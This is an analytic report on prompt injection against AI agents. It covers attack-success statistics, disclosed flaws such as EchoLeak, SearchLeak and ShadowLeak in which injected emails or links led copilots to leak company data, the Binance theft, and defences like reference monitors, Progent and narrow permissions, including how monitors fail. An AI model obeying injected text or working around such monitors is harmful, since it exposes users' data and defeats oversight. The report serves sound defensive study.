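Researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the practice tasks and yielded 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and yielded 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack absent from their training. The strongest of these hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5 per cent of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5 per cent.

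Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the percentages represent 19 and 11 of the 40 tasks in the final test, so some of the gap could be chance. However, the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the original model. Both trained copies resisted attacks on many of these tasks, so the experiment does not show that training on attacks is worse than no training.

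He and colleagues think that variety explains much of the difference. Once an attack tool finds a method that works, it tends to repeat that method in different words, and training on thousands of near-copies may fix only one weakness. Their system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding methods it has not used before. Against agents trained this way, attackers who could revise their attempts succeeded on between 0 and 10 per cent of the difficult tasks, depending on the model. The agents did about as well on ordinary tasks as before training.

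Nobody yet knows whether the largest commercial models would show the same effect. But when a company says it has trained an agent on thousands of successful attacks, that means little unless it also says how varied the attacks were.

### Repeated attempts

Because a model's responses vary, an attack that fails once may work later. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

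1 − (1 − p)^n

Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so (1 − p)^n is the chance that all of them fail.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured rates for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. They are well below what the formula predicts for a large number of attempts:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction from the formula |
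|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The Decoder attributes the figures to a benchmark from Gray Swan, while *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* says they come from coding tests. Anthropic's system card, which reports a model's test results, covers the coding tests and a Gray Swan benchmark for tool use in separate sections.

The formula is inaccurate because p varies between test cases. The 4.7 per cent is an average over cases where attacks work fairly often and cases where they almost never do. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the first group but make little difference in the second.

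The measured rates are very close to those expected if each attempt had a 7.5 per cent chance of success in 63 per cent of cases and no chance in the rest. The average success rate would then be 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 34 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after a hundred. Other mixtures could produce similar numbers, so this doesn't prove that 37 per cent of the cases were safe. In some of them, an attack might have succeeded after a thousand attempts, or after one attempt by a more skilful attacker.

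For a company with a single agent, the average can mislead in either direction. If its agent is one of the vulnerable cases in this example, an attacker with a hundred attempts is almost certain to succeed. Limiting attempts to three, as a bank might do with each applicant's passport uploads, would reduce the attacker's chance to about 21 per cent for each identity used.

CAISI found the same pattern when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks had five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent with 25 attempts. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate would have been almost 100 per cent. CAISI recommends reporting the success rate for each goal separately, because a low rate for stealing files may matter more than a high rate for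 sending harmless emails.

The type of agent can affect attack success rates as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8 per cent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the success rate within 200 attempts to 57.1 per cent.

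### Rates for more recent models

Results from mid-2026 are much lower, but the developers count different things:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three versions. In the company's tests of indirect injection, average success rates were 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 per cent for Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These rates count the share of attack attempts that succeeded. For direct attacks, Sol's rate was only about 0.05 per cent.
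- Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 worked as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software.

The figures for GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 do not show which model is safer. The tests used different attacks, and OpenAI's figure is an average over individual attempts, while the Gray Swan figure is the success rate when attackers get 15 attempts. Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 makes more sense because both figures come from the same kind of test.

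The browser result is impressive, but with no failures in 129 independent scenarios, the true failure rate for similar scenarios could still be about 2 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings. A browser agent from another company may also lack the safeguards in Anthropic's software.

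The mid-2026 rates may not apply to models OpenAI and Anthropic have released since, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. A review of the system card for Fable 5.2's predecessor, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports a further improvement in resistance to indirect injection.

### Competitors and ordinary attackers

Participants in Gray Swan's indirect-injection competition had advantages that most attackers lack. They saw the agent's whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, knew that the agent would read their text, and got immediate feedback. An applicant trying to attack a bank's identity check would have to guess much of this from the bank's website and replies.

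Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That bound does not cover attackers who exchange several messages with an agent and adapt their approach. A criminal who expects to steal millions may also spend far more time and money than someone competing for part of a $40,000 prize.

The rates also depend on who enters, because a few skilled participants had a large influence on the results. Most ordinary attackers are probably less skilled, but they can copy published attacks.

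Competitions also don't measure how often attackers will target a particular company. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, a firm that receives two attacks a year can expect one successful attack per century, while one that receives a thousand a day can expect five per day. Reports of attacks on deployed systems are better evidence of how often people try.

Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is helping to fund a three-week contest in which participants attack agents in the software that customers use. The contest should reveal weaknesses that tests with simulated tools miss, though the participants will still be people who chose to compete for prize money.

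## Flaws and attacks reported in deployed systems

Public reports about prompt injection in systems in daily use mix three levels of evidence. For a bank's identity check, they would look like this:

- Disclosed flaw: a researcher shows the bank that text in a passport could make its agent reveal other customers' records, and the bank fixes the agent.
- Observed attempt: the bank finds such text in a passport that a real applicant uploaded, whether or not the agent obeyed it.
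- Confirmed incident: the bank establishes that the agent obeyed and that the applicant obtained someone else's details.

The best-known cases, including all those in Microsoft's copilots described below, are disclosed flaws.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and other files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at the security company Aim told Microsoft in January 2025 about a flaw they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim published its report on 11 June.

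The untrusted input was an email, which any outsider could send. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that Copilot followed instructions in the email, retrieved company data from outside the email, and put that data into a web request that the attacker could observe. The employee did not have to click on anything. Copilot was a confused deputy because it used its own access to the company's files on behalf of a sender who had no right to read them.

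Microsoft said it knew of no customer attacked through the flaw. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install (The Hacker News, *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*). *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in a production system. The product was in wide use, but researchers extracted the data. Their attack also got past a filter Microsoft had built to catch injections, which fits the poor record of such filters in tests with adaptive attacks.

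Aim described EchoLeak as the first AI vulnerability that needed no click, but Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already found in a dozen products. All of them relied on the lethal trifecta. If that is right, blocking the route by which data leaves one product does little to protect other products with the same trifecta.

### Copilot flaws disclosed in 2026

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents. The security company Capsule Security found that an outsider could attack such an agent through a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's platform for sharing files and collecting information, and named the flaw ShareLeak. An agent that processed the form could send data to a server the attacker controlled, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). The data an agent could read would depend on what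 the company had connected to it.

According to Claw Times, Capsule reported the flaw, CVE-2026-21520, to Microsoft on 24 November 2025, and it was patched on 15 January 2026. The advisory data in STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) lists it as "Not Exploited" with an official fix. Claw Times also reports that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. The advisory data does not confirm this, and the claim needs to be tested on the patched product before anyone relies on it.

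SearchLeak affected the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The untrusted input was a link that an attacker prepared and an employee clicked. It led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary filters for suspicious links were unlikely to flag it. Varonis, the company that discovered the flaw, reports in *SearchLeak* (2026) that an attacker could take emails, meeting details, private company files and the one-time codes that people use to log in to other services. The attack chained prompt injection with two conventional web flaws to extract the data.

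Microsoft assigned SearchLeak the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026, according to The Next Web, and had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published its findings on 15 June. Nobody had reported an attack on a customer. Because the flaw exposes login codes, it is more serious than a leak of old correspondence. A thief with a valid code and a password may be able to enter accounts that Copilot cannot reach.

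EchoLeak and SearchLeak appeared a year apart in the same family of products. EchoLeak began with an email and SearchLeak with a link, so a fix specific to email would not have stopped SearchLeak. In both attacks, Copilot could read much of what the employee could read.

### What severity scores measure

News reports on these flaws usually lead with a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The base score depends on features of the flaw, such as whether an attacker needs an account, whether the victim must do something, and how much data the attacker could expose. It does not measure how many attacks have taken place.

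Experts can also disagree about a flaw's features. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft scored SearchLeak at 6.5 and the database gave it 7.5, as The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reports. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) says the SearchLeak scores differ because Microsoft counted the click as something the victim had to do and the database did not. Microsoft's reading seems better, since the published attack did require a click. Microsoft still labelled SearchLeak "critical" on its own separate scale.

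STAR Labs lists ShareLeak with a severity of 7.5 and an estimated 1.4 per cent chance of exploitation within the next 30 days. That estimate is low, but it was higher than those for about 70 per cent of catalogued flaws, most of which attackers are not expected to use in any given month.

### Disclosed flaws in other agents

Researchers found ShadowLeak, a flaw much like EchoLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that carries out long searches and writes reports. The flaw affected users who had connected the agent to their Gmail account and allowed it to browse the web. An attacker's email could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* dates the researchers' report to June 2025 and the fix to early August, and mentions no known victims.

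The request that carried the stolen data in ShadowLeak came from OpenAI's servers, not from the user's computer, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers and laptops could have missed the theft.

Capsule's 2026 findings also covered Agentforce, the agent platform of the business software company Salesforce. In that case, the input came through a public form for prospective customers. Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now requires human confirmation by default when an agent acts by email. Confirmation could stop variants that the repair does not cover, but only if employees read what they confirm, which Anthropic's professional testers mostly did not do.

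Agents that work on software have similar flaws. In December 2025, the security company Aikido reported that text in a public bug report, which anyone could file, could influence agents connected to software projects. An Aikido researcher demonstrated this on the project for Google's Gemini command-line agent and obtained secret access keys that only a trusted program should have had, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). Google patched the flaw within four days.

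In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and an agent's stored memory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) treats the attacks as examples of a shared flaw, but the label "prompt injection" does not fit the Chrome attack, which relied on a forged click. Manifold Security found that the assistant started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, without checking that the click was real. Another browser extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

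In that attack, the assistant's ordinary code accepted a false signal that the user wanted one of Anthropic's own tasks, so no injected text had to mislead the model. Even a model that resisted every injection would have remained exposed, but a conventional check on the origin of the click could have prevented the attack. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, or critical if the user had told Claude to act without asking, because the assistant would then read the data silently.

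Researchers and vendors do not always agree on what counts as a flaw. In April 2026, OX Security reported what it considered a systemic weakness in the Model Context Protocol, the standard that TrendAI's passport agent used to reach its database. SmarterArticles reports that Anthropic, the protocol's creator, replied that the behaviour was intentional. A count of acknowledged vulnerabilities would omit such a case, even if firms that use the protocol have to guard against it.

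### Attempts in customer traffic

Reports of attempted attacks come from those who can inspect the traffic, such as Check Point, which sells security products. Its detections of indirect prompt injection rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of all the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles, which cites Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026*.

Check Point's figure is a share of prompts, not of companies, agents or people. One malicious email can appear in many prompts, because an agent's application sends the whole conversation back to the model after each tool call. If Check Point counted each of those prompts, an agent that read one bad email and then made ten tool calls could account for ten or more detections. The figure doesn't measure how many attackers there were or how many agents obeyed them.

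The published percentage comes without a description of the detection method, which matters because some detectors flag a lot of harmless text, as the résumé study found. But false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole rise. A fivefold increase to nearly 1 per cent implies a starting rate of about 0.2 per cent. Even if every detection in March was a false alarm, the same detector on the same kind of traffic would have produced only about a fifth of the detections in May. The rest would need another cause, such as more attacks, more security testing by the companies themselves, a change to the detector, or new customers whose agents read more outside material.

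A share of prompts also cannot be converted into a share of documents or web pages, because an agent may read the same poisoned page many times, and a page that no agent visits never appears in customer traffic. The figure in the résumé study was also about 1 per cent, but it was a share of files, and most of the flagged files contained no instruction to a model, so the similarity to Check Point's figure is a coincidence.

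Other figures cited alongside these cover attacks carried out with AI rather than prompt injection against someone else's AI. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), for example, cites an 89 per cent annual rise in "AI-enabled attacks" and a case in which an AI agent broke into more than 600 firewalls. A criminal can use a model to write malicious code or operate stolen accounts even if the victim uses no AI.

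*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were also developing tools to attack agents. Such tools could help people who lack the skill to design their own attacks, much as participants in red-team competitions reused one successful attack across many scenarios. But tools under development are evidence of preparation, not of attempted or successful attacks.

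### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Binance's investigation found that the hackers had used one of its internal AI tools, but it is not yet clear whether they did so by prompt injection.

Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives this sequence from Binance's report:

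1. In June, an engineer who worked on the company's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a malicious copy of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
2. In September, a second engineer took part in a fake job interview and downloaded an "assignment" onto a work computer. It contained malicious code.
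3. On 20 October, the hackers used the second engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it compromised the computers of the first engineer and a third.
4. On the first engineer's computer they found a token, a digital credential that allowed its holder to install programs on Binance's systems.
5. On 29 October, they logged in to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to install a program, and ran the script that started the theft.

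Hackers moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five of Binance's wallets within four minutes. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' techniques. Access to the tool from one engineer's computer helped the hackers take over two others, but the published accounts do not include how this worked, what the tool was for or which model it used. The tool's permissions are also unpublished and can only be inferred from the result.

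Several explanations fit. If the tool could run commands on colleagues' computers, the hackers could have posed as the second engineer and asked it to do so. They might have altered the tool's software so that it delivered malicious code to everyone who used it, or found passwords in its records. They might also have planted text that the tool later read while working for the other two engineers. Only this last possibility would be indirect prompt injection. Binance has not said which of these happened, so it is unclear whether the attack used prompt injection.

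The distinction affects the remedy. If the hackers simply used the tool as a logged-in employee, training a model to ignore instructions in documents would not have helped, but narrower permissions would have, provided the tool did not need to control other people's computers. Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that it found the old controls inadequate, although a company would probably rebuild a compromised tool anyway.

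In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the hack was new because of the victim's AI, not the attacker's. Segal lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission to install programs, and says that "None of it required a model". Binance's account supports this. Hackers have used fake interviews and stolen credentials for years without needing AI.

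It is harder to judge how much the AI tool contributed. The hackers already controlled one engineer's computer inside the company and might have found another way to the other two. However they obtained the token, it was enough to install a program on the wallet system. Restricting the token to approved computers, or requiring a second engineer's consent to use it, might have stopped the theft even with the AI tool fully compromised.

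### Reviews of agents' permissions and defences

Few companies publish what their agents may do, so reviewers have tried to assess the products from outside. The *AI Risk Quadrant*, a review published in June 2026, scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents on attack surface (the number of ways an attacker can reach the agent), blast radius (the damage a hijacked agent could do with its permissions and data), and the strength of their defences.

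The reviewers placed 11 per cent of agents in a category called "Fortified Leaders", for products with a large attack surface and strong defences. The figure came from scores, not from a trial in which agents received a malicious document. Tech Times misreported it under a headline saying that only 11 per cent of agents "survive a single hostile document".

The category also leaves out some of the safest designs. A parser that reads one passport, has no tools and returns six fields for ordinary code to check has a small attack surface. It therefore could not be a "Fortified Leader", and the headline would count it among the agents that failed. An agent with strong defences might qualify even with permission to read a whole customer database, because the category, as Tech Times describes it, depends on attack surface and defences but not on blast radius.

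The review also states that nearly all the agents met the conditions for one hostile document to take them over. This claim is more plausible, because most useful agents read outside material and can act on it. Those conditions make an attack possible, but they don't show how often it would work. Claude Opus 4.5 met them throughout Gray Swan's competition, yet nearly every attempt against it failed.

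The most useful finding is that agents that write software and agents that operate a computer had the widest attack surfaces, the greatest potential for damage and the weakest defences. Their tasks require broad access, and they read material from many strangers. A company could use this finding to decide which agents to examine first, but it would still have to check its own set-up, because the same product may have access to one folder in one firm and every server in another.

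The same coverage also reports that none of 13 agents tested in a benchmark called BeSafe-Bench completed 40 per cent of its tasks while obeying all the safety rules. An agent can fall short by breaking rules or by being unable to do the tasks, so the result does not measure how often agents behave unsafely. The coverage also cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 92 per cent of security professionals were worried about the effects of AI agents. Their worry may be well founded, but an opinion survey cannot establish how many of their employers' agents have excessive permissions.

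### Reporting bias

Some risks look larger in public reports than they are, and others are missing. Security companies have good reason to look for flaws in famous products and publish them under memorable names, but they rarely report failed attacks. Three named flaws in Microsoft's copilots therefore do not show that those copilots are weaker than rival products, which may have received less attention.

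Some databases record a flaw as if it had caused harm. In the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, the entry *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that describes the flaw as "directly causing harm through unauthorized data exfiltration", although the data theft on record was the researchers' demonstration. A count of attacks based on the monitor's entries would wrongly include this one. The OECD states that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

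Real thefts can be missing from the public record because an injection becomes a public incident only if the victim notices the loss, traces it to the injected text and tells someone. In a hypothetical example, if 100 companies lost data this way in a year, 30 noticed, 10 of those found the cause and two of those published it, the record would show two incidents. Because each step removes some of the cases left by the previous one, even moderate gaps in detection and disclosure can hide most cases.

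Agents make the first two steps harder than usual. The ShadowLeak attack would have left no trace on the victim's own network, and Microsoft's Copilot has at times failed to record what it read. A vendor's statement that it knows of no exploitation is stronger evidence if the vendor kept complete records and searched them. A vendor that runs the service is in a better position to search than its customers are, but it also has an interest in finding nothing.

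People also have personal reasons to stay silent. Segal points out that an employee who suspects a job interview was fake must admit to job-hunting to report it. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but the incentive exists wherever attackers use fake interviews, and it delays the start of a company's investigation.

Flaws in agents that companies build for their own use are probably the least likely to become public. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities mainly covers products that many customers share, so a bank that found a flaw in its own identity-check agent could fix it without telling anyone. Binance disclosed the role of its internal AI tool only after one of the largest thefts ever recorded.

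## Tests of limits on reading, writing and triggering

A company can decide in advance what a hijacked agent would be able to do, even though it may never learn from public reports whether attackers have hijacked an agent like its own. David C advises developers to focus on safeguards that use no language model and that limit the system's actions, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. In one simulated test, such limits cut the attack success rate from about 40 per cent to 1 per cent. In another, on agents that run shell commands, they made no clear difference.

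### Reference monitors

A reference monitor is code that checks every request a program makes and permits or refuses it by a fixed rule. In an agent, it sits between the model and the tools. When the model calls the email tool, the monitor checks the call against its rules, and the application sends the email only if the rules allow it. A rule against emailing outsiders blocks all such emails, whether the user or an injection prompted them, so the monitor doesn't need to detect whether the agent has read an injection.

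The idea comes from a 1972 report for the US Air Force by James Anderson. As *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* recounts, Anderson set three requirements: every request must pass through the monitor, nobody may tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. An agent with a second, unmonitored route to the internet violates the first requirement. An agent that can edit its own rules file violates the second. A monitor that uses a language model to judge requests has trouble meeting the third, because nobody can check in advance how the model will answer every request.

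### How Progent's rules work

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for tool calls. Each of its rules names a tool, sets conditions on the values in the call, and either allows or forbids calls that meet them. Rules that forbid calls take priority over rules that allow them, and the monitor refuses any call that no rule covers. By default, the agent receives an error message after a refusal and continues its task, but a rule can instead stop the agent or refer the call to the user.

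In the main example for Progent, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so new rules allow the agent to read recent emails and post on Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, a narrower rule allows messages to that name only. One of the recent emails contains an injection that leads the agent to try to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

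People write the rules that apply to every task, such as a company's ban on deleting customer records. A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything untrusted. The model also proposes changes as the agent learns more, and by then it is reading material that an attacker may have written.

Because an injection may fool the model into proposing a dangerous permission, Progent checks every rule change the model proposes with a solver, a program that can prove whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones refused. A change that allows no such call takes effect at once. Any other change needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance, and the model cannot approve it itself.

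The monitor enforces its rules even when they are wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Progent also doesn't prevent misleading text in the agent's answers or bad choices among permitted actions. If an agent may buy any laptop under £1,000, a planted review could steer it to the attacker's £999 laptop without breaking a rule.

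### Results on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark that CAISI also used. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: banking, Slack, travel, and an office with email, calendars and files. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security test cases. The benchmark records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

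With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of the rules, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent still completed about as many tasks. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the rate fell from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate for GPT-4o fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate ones, and rules written by people stopped them all.

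The 1.0 per cent figure comes from a test in which the software approved every proposed widening of the rules, to imitate a careless user. Nothing prevented a fooled model from getting the permissions it requested, so the figure does not test Progent's guarantee. It shows that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible rules and that the monitor enforced them. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every widening, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of changes widened the rules, so the reviewer had few to check, although people who approve requests all day may be less careful.

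Most of the benefit came from the rules the model wrote before the agent read anything untrusted. When those rules stayed fixed for the whole task, the attack success rate was 2.5 per cent. A bank whose agent does the same job every day could write such rules once, by hand, and do without the model that updates them.

The AgentDojo test provides less evidence about limits on reading. Shi and colleagues let the agent use all read-only tools they considered non-sensitive, whatever the task, because agents need them to gather information. Progent's success in the test was therefore mainly in stopping unwanted writes and triggers. TrendAI's passport agent did its damage by reading other customers' records, which a general permission to read the customer table would still have allowed.

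AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed, so other researchers have tried adaptive ones. Five defences had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on a GPT-4o mini agent, but Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that only one of them, Progent, also withstood adaptive attacks. Across the defences they tested, attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever a document said. Such requests also give whoever writes the agent's rules little information to base them on.

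### A rerun on a small model

In June 2026, researchers at LaunchSafe published a smaller test of Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. LaunchSafe builds security tools on the same principle, so it has an interest in the result. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. In each of three AgentDojo settings, they ran eight user tasks against all of the setting's attack goals, and they repeated the whole test three times. The last two columns show the share of user tasks the agent completed under the standard attack.

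| Setting | Attack success, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The banking result is the most convincing because attack success fell by nine-tenths and the agent completed as many tasks as before. On Slack, the defended agent completed fewer than half as many tasks, so attacks may have failed partly because it was doing less overall. The office setting shows only the defence's drawbacks, because the undefended agent had already ignored every injection there. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task, mostly to write and update rules.

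The adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the rules, the only part of Progent that an injection can fool. On average, it did no better than the standard attack. The researchers suspect that the changes meant to fool the rule-writing model made the attack less effective against the agent, so the low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

The researchers call their study one small data point, which fits the idea that fixed monitors are harder to beat than filters but does not establish it. The study covered one defence, one weak model and one kind of adaptive attack. Its most important omission is that it did not test an attack that reaches its goal entirely through permitted calls, which a monitor lets through by design.

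### Agents that type commands

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) found much worse results when it tested permission controls on agents that work through a shell, a text interface for giving a computer commands. Each agent had a single tool, which ran one command per turn, and used it to read files, edit code, install software and contact other computers. The attackers' goals included stealing login keys, creating administrator accounts and switching off safeguards.

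Progent's rules refer to named tools, so the researchers had to adapt it. Their version split each command into parts and checked them against a list of operations that the user's task seemed to need. They tested this version on five models, with about 200 combinations of task and attack for each.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | With adapted Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, with adapted Progent |
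|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 27.1% | Not recorded | Not recorded |

They also tested a control based on the principles of CaMeL, a design that tracks where data came from. Nine of the ten comparisons showed no change that the researchers could distinguish from chance. The exception was the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the adapted Progent. That model's low starting rate may be misleading, because a spending limit cut its runs short in the benchmark's main test. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating its low rate in that test as evidence of robustness.

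INFUSE's measure of success may also understate the benefit of the permission controls. A language model read the record of each run and counted the attack as successful if the agent had adopted the attacker's aim. An agent that decided to send out a login key could therefore count as compromised even if the monitor refused the command. AgentDojo, by contrast, counts only attacks that the agent carries out. INFUSE has a separate check for actual effects, such as altered files, but the published comparison of permission controls uses only the model's verdicts, so it cannot show how much damage the controls prevented.

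The same scoring also works for defences that change the model itself. SecAlign, the version of Llama trained to resist injections, cut the rate from 29.6 to 7.8 per cent at the larger of two model sizes. But INFUSE did not adapt its attacks to the defence, and SecAlign did badly against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

With the adapted Progent, three of the four models with recorded results completed between 64 and 75 per cent fewer tasks, and this drop is not just a result of the scoring. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations, so the study does not show that Progent fails where agents use separate, named tools.

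### Why the size of a command matters

A tool for sending Slack messages has separate fields for the recipient and the text. If a rule requires the recipient to be a particular person, the monitor only has to compare two names. A similar rule is harder to check for a shell command, because the program, the file and the destination are all in one string, and many different commands can have the same effect.

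Some ordinary commands also let an agent do too much. A developer who lets an agent run a project's test script has permitted everything the script does, which may include reading private files and contacting a server. If the rules forbid scripts, a coding agent can't do much of its work. This choice may have come up constantly with the adapted Progent in INFUSE, which would help explain why the agents completed so few tasks.

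If an agent needs a shell, it is better to enforce limits at the point where its commands take effect. An operating system can deny the agent's account access to a folder of login keys, however the command is written, and a firewall can block connections to any server not on an approved list. Developers can give agents with more predictable jobs a few narrow functions instead of a shell.

Nguyen and colleagues have some indirect evidence that separate tools help. They repeated 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded through the shell, this time in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which offer the model structured tools. Only 22.4 per cent succeeded again. But some would have failed on any second attempt, and the two products differ from the test software in other ways.

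A check on tool calls can disrupt ordinary work less than it did in INFUSE. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested a personal agent called OpenClaw on a real server, with test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The defence combined a filter on incoming text with an authorisation check on each tool call. With OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, it stopped every attack in the benchmark from reaching its goal, either by blocking the call or by holding it for a person to review. It interrupted 1 per cent of 899 tool calls in harmless work. The researchers tailored the defence to their benchmark and warn against treating it as universal protection.

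### A passport check with narrow permissions

A passport check doesn't need a shell, because the bank knows in advance which steps the software should take. Suppose the bank has 100,000 customers. The first row of this table describes an agent like TrendAI's, which could send any query to the database. The other rows divide the work among three components.

| Component | Read | Write | Trigger | Customer records within reach |
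|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with full database access | Every record | Any field of any record | The confirmation page | 100,000 |
| Extraction | The text of one passport | The passport fields of this application | Nothing | 1 |
| Comparison | Those fields, the applicant's form and the passport issuer's reply | A result for each field | One query to the issuer | 1 |
| Approval | The comparison results for this application | Accept, refuse or refer | Opening this account, or a referral to staff | 1 |

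The extraction model can reach only the applicant's own record. It does not even need a connection to the database, because ordinary code can save the fields it returns. The approval component has the most dangerous permission, so the bank should use ordinary code or a member of staff for approvals.

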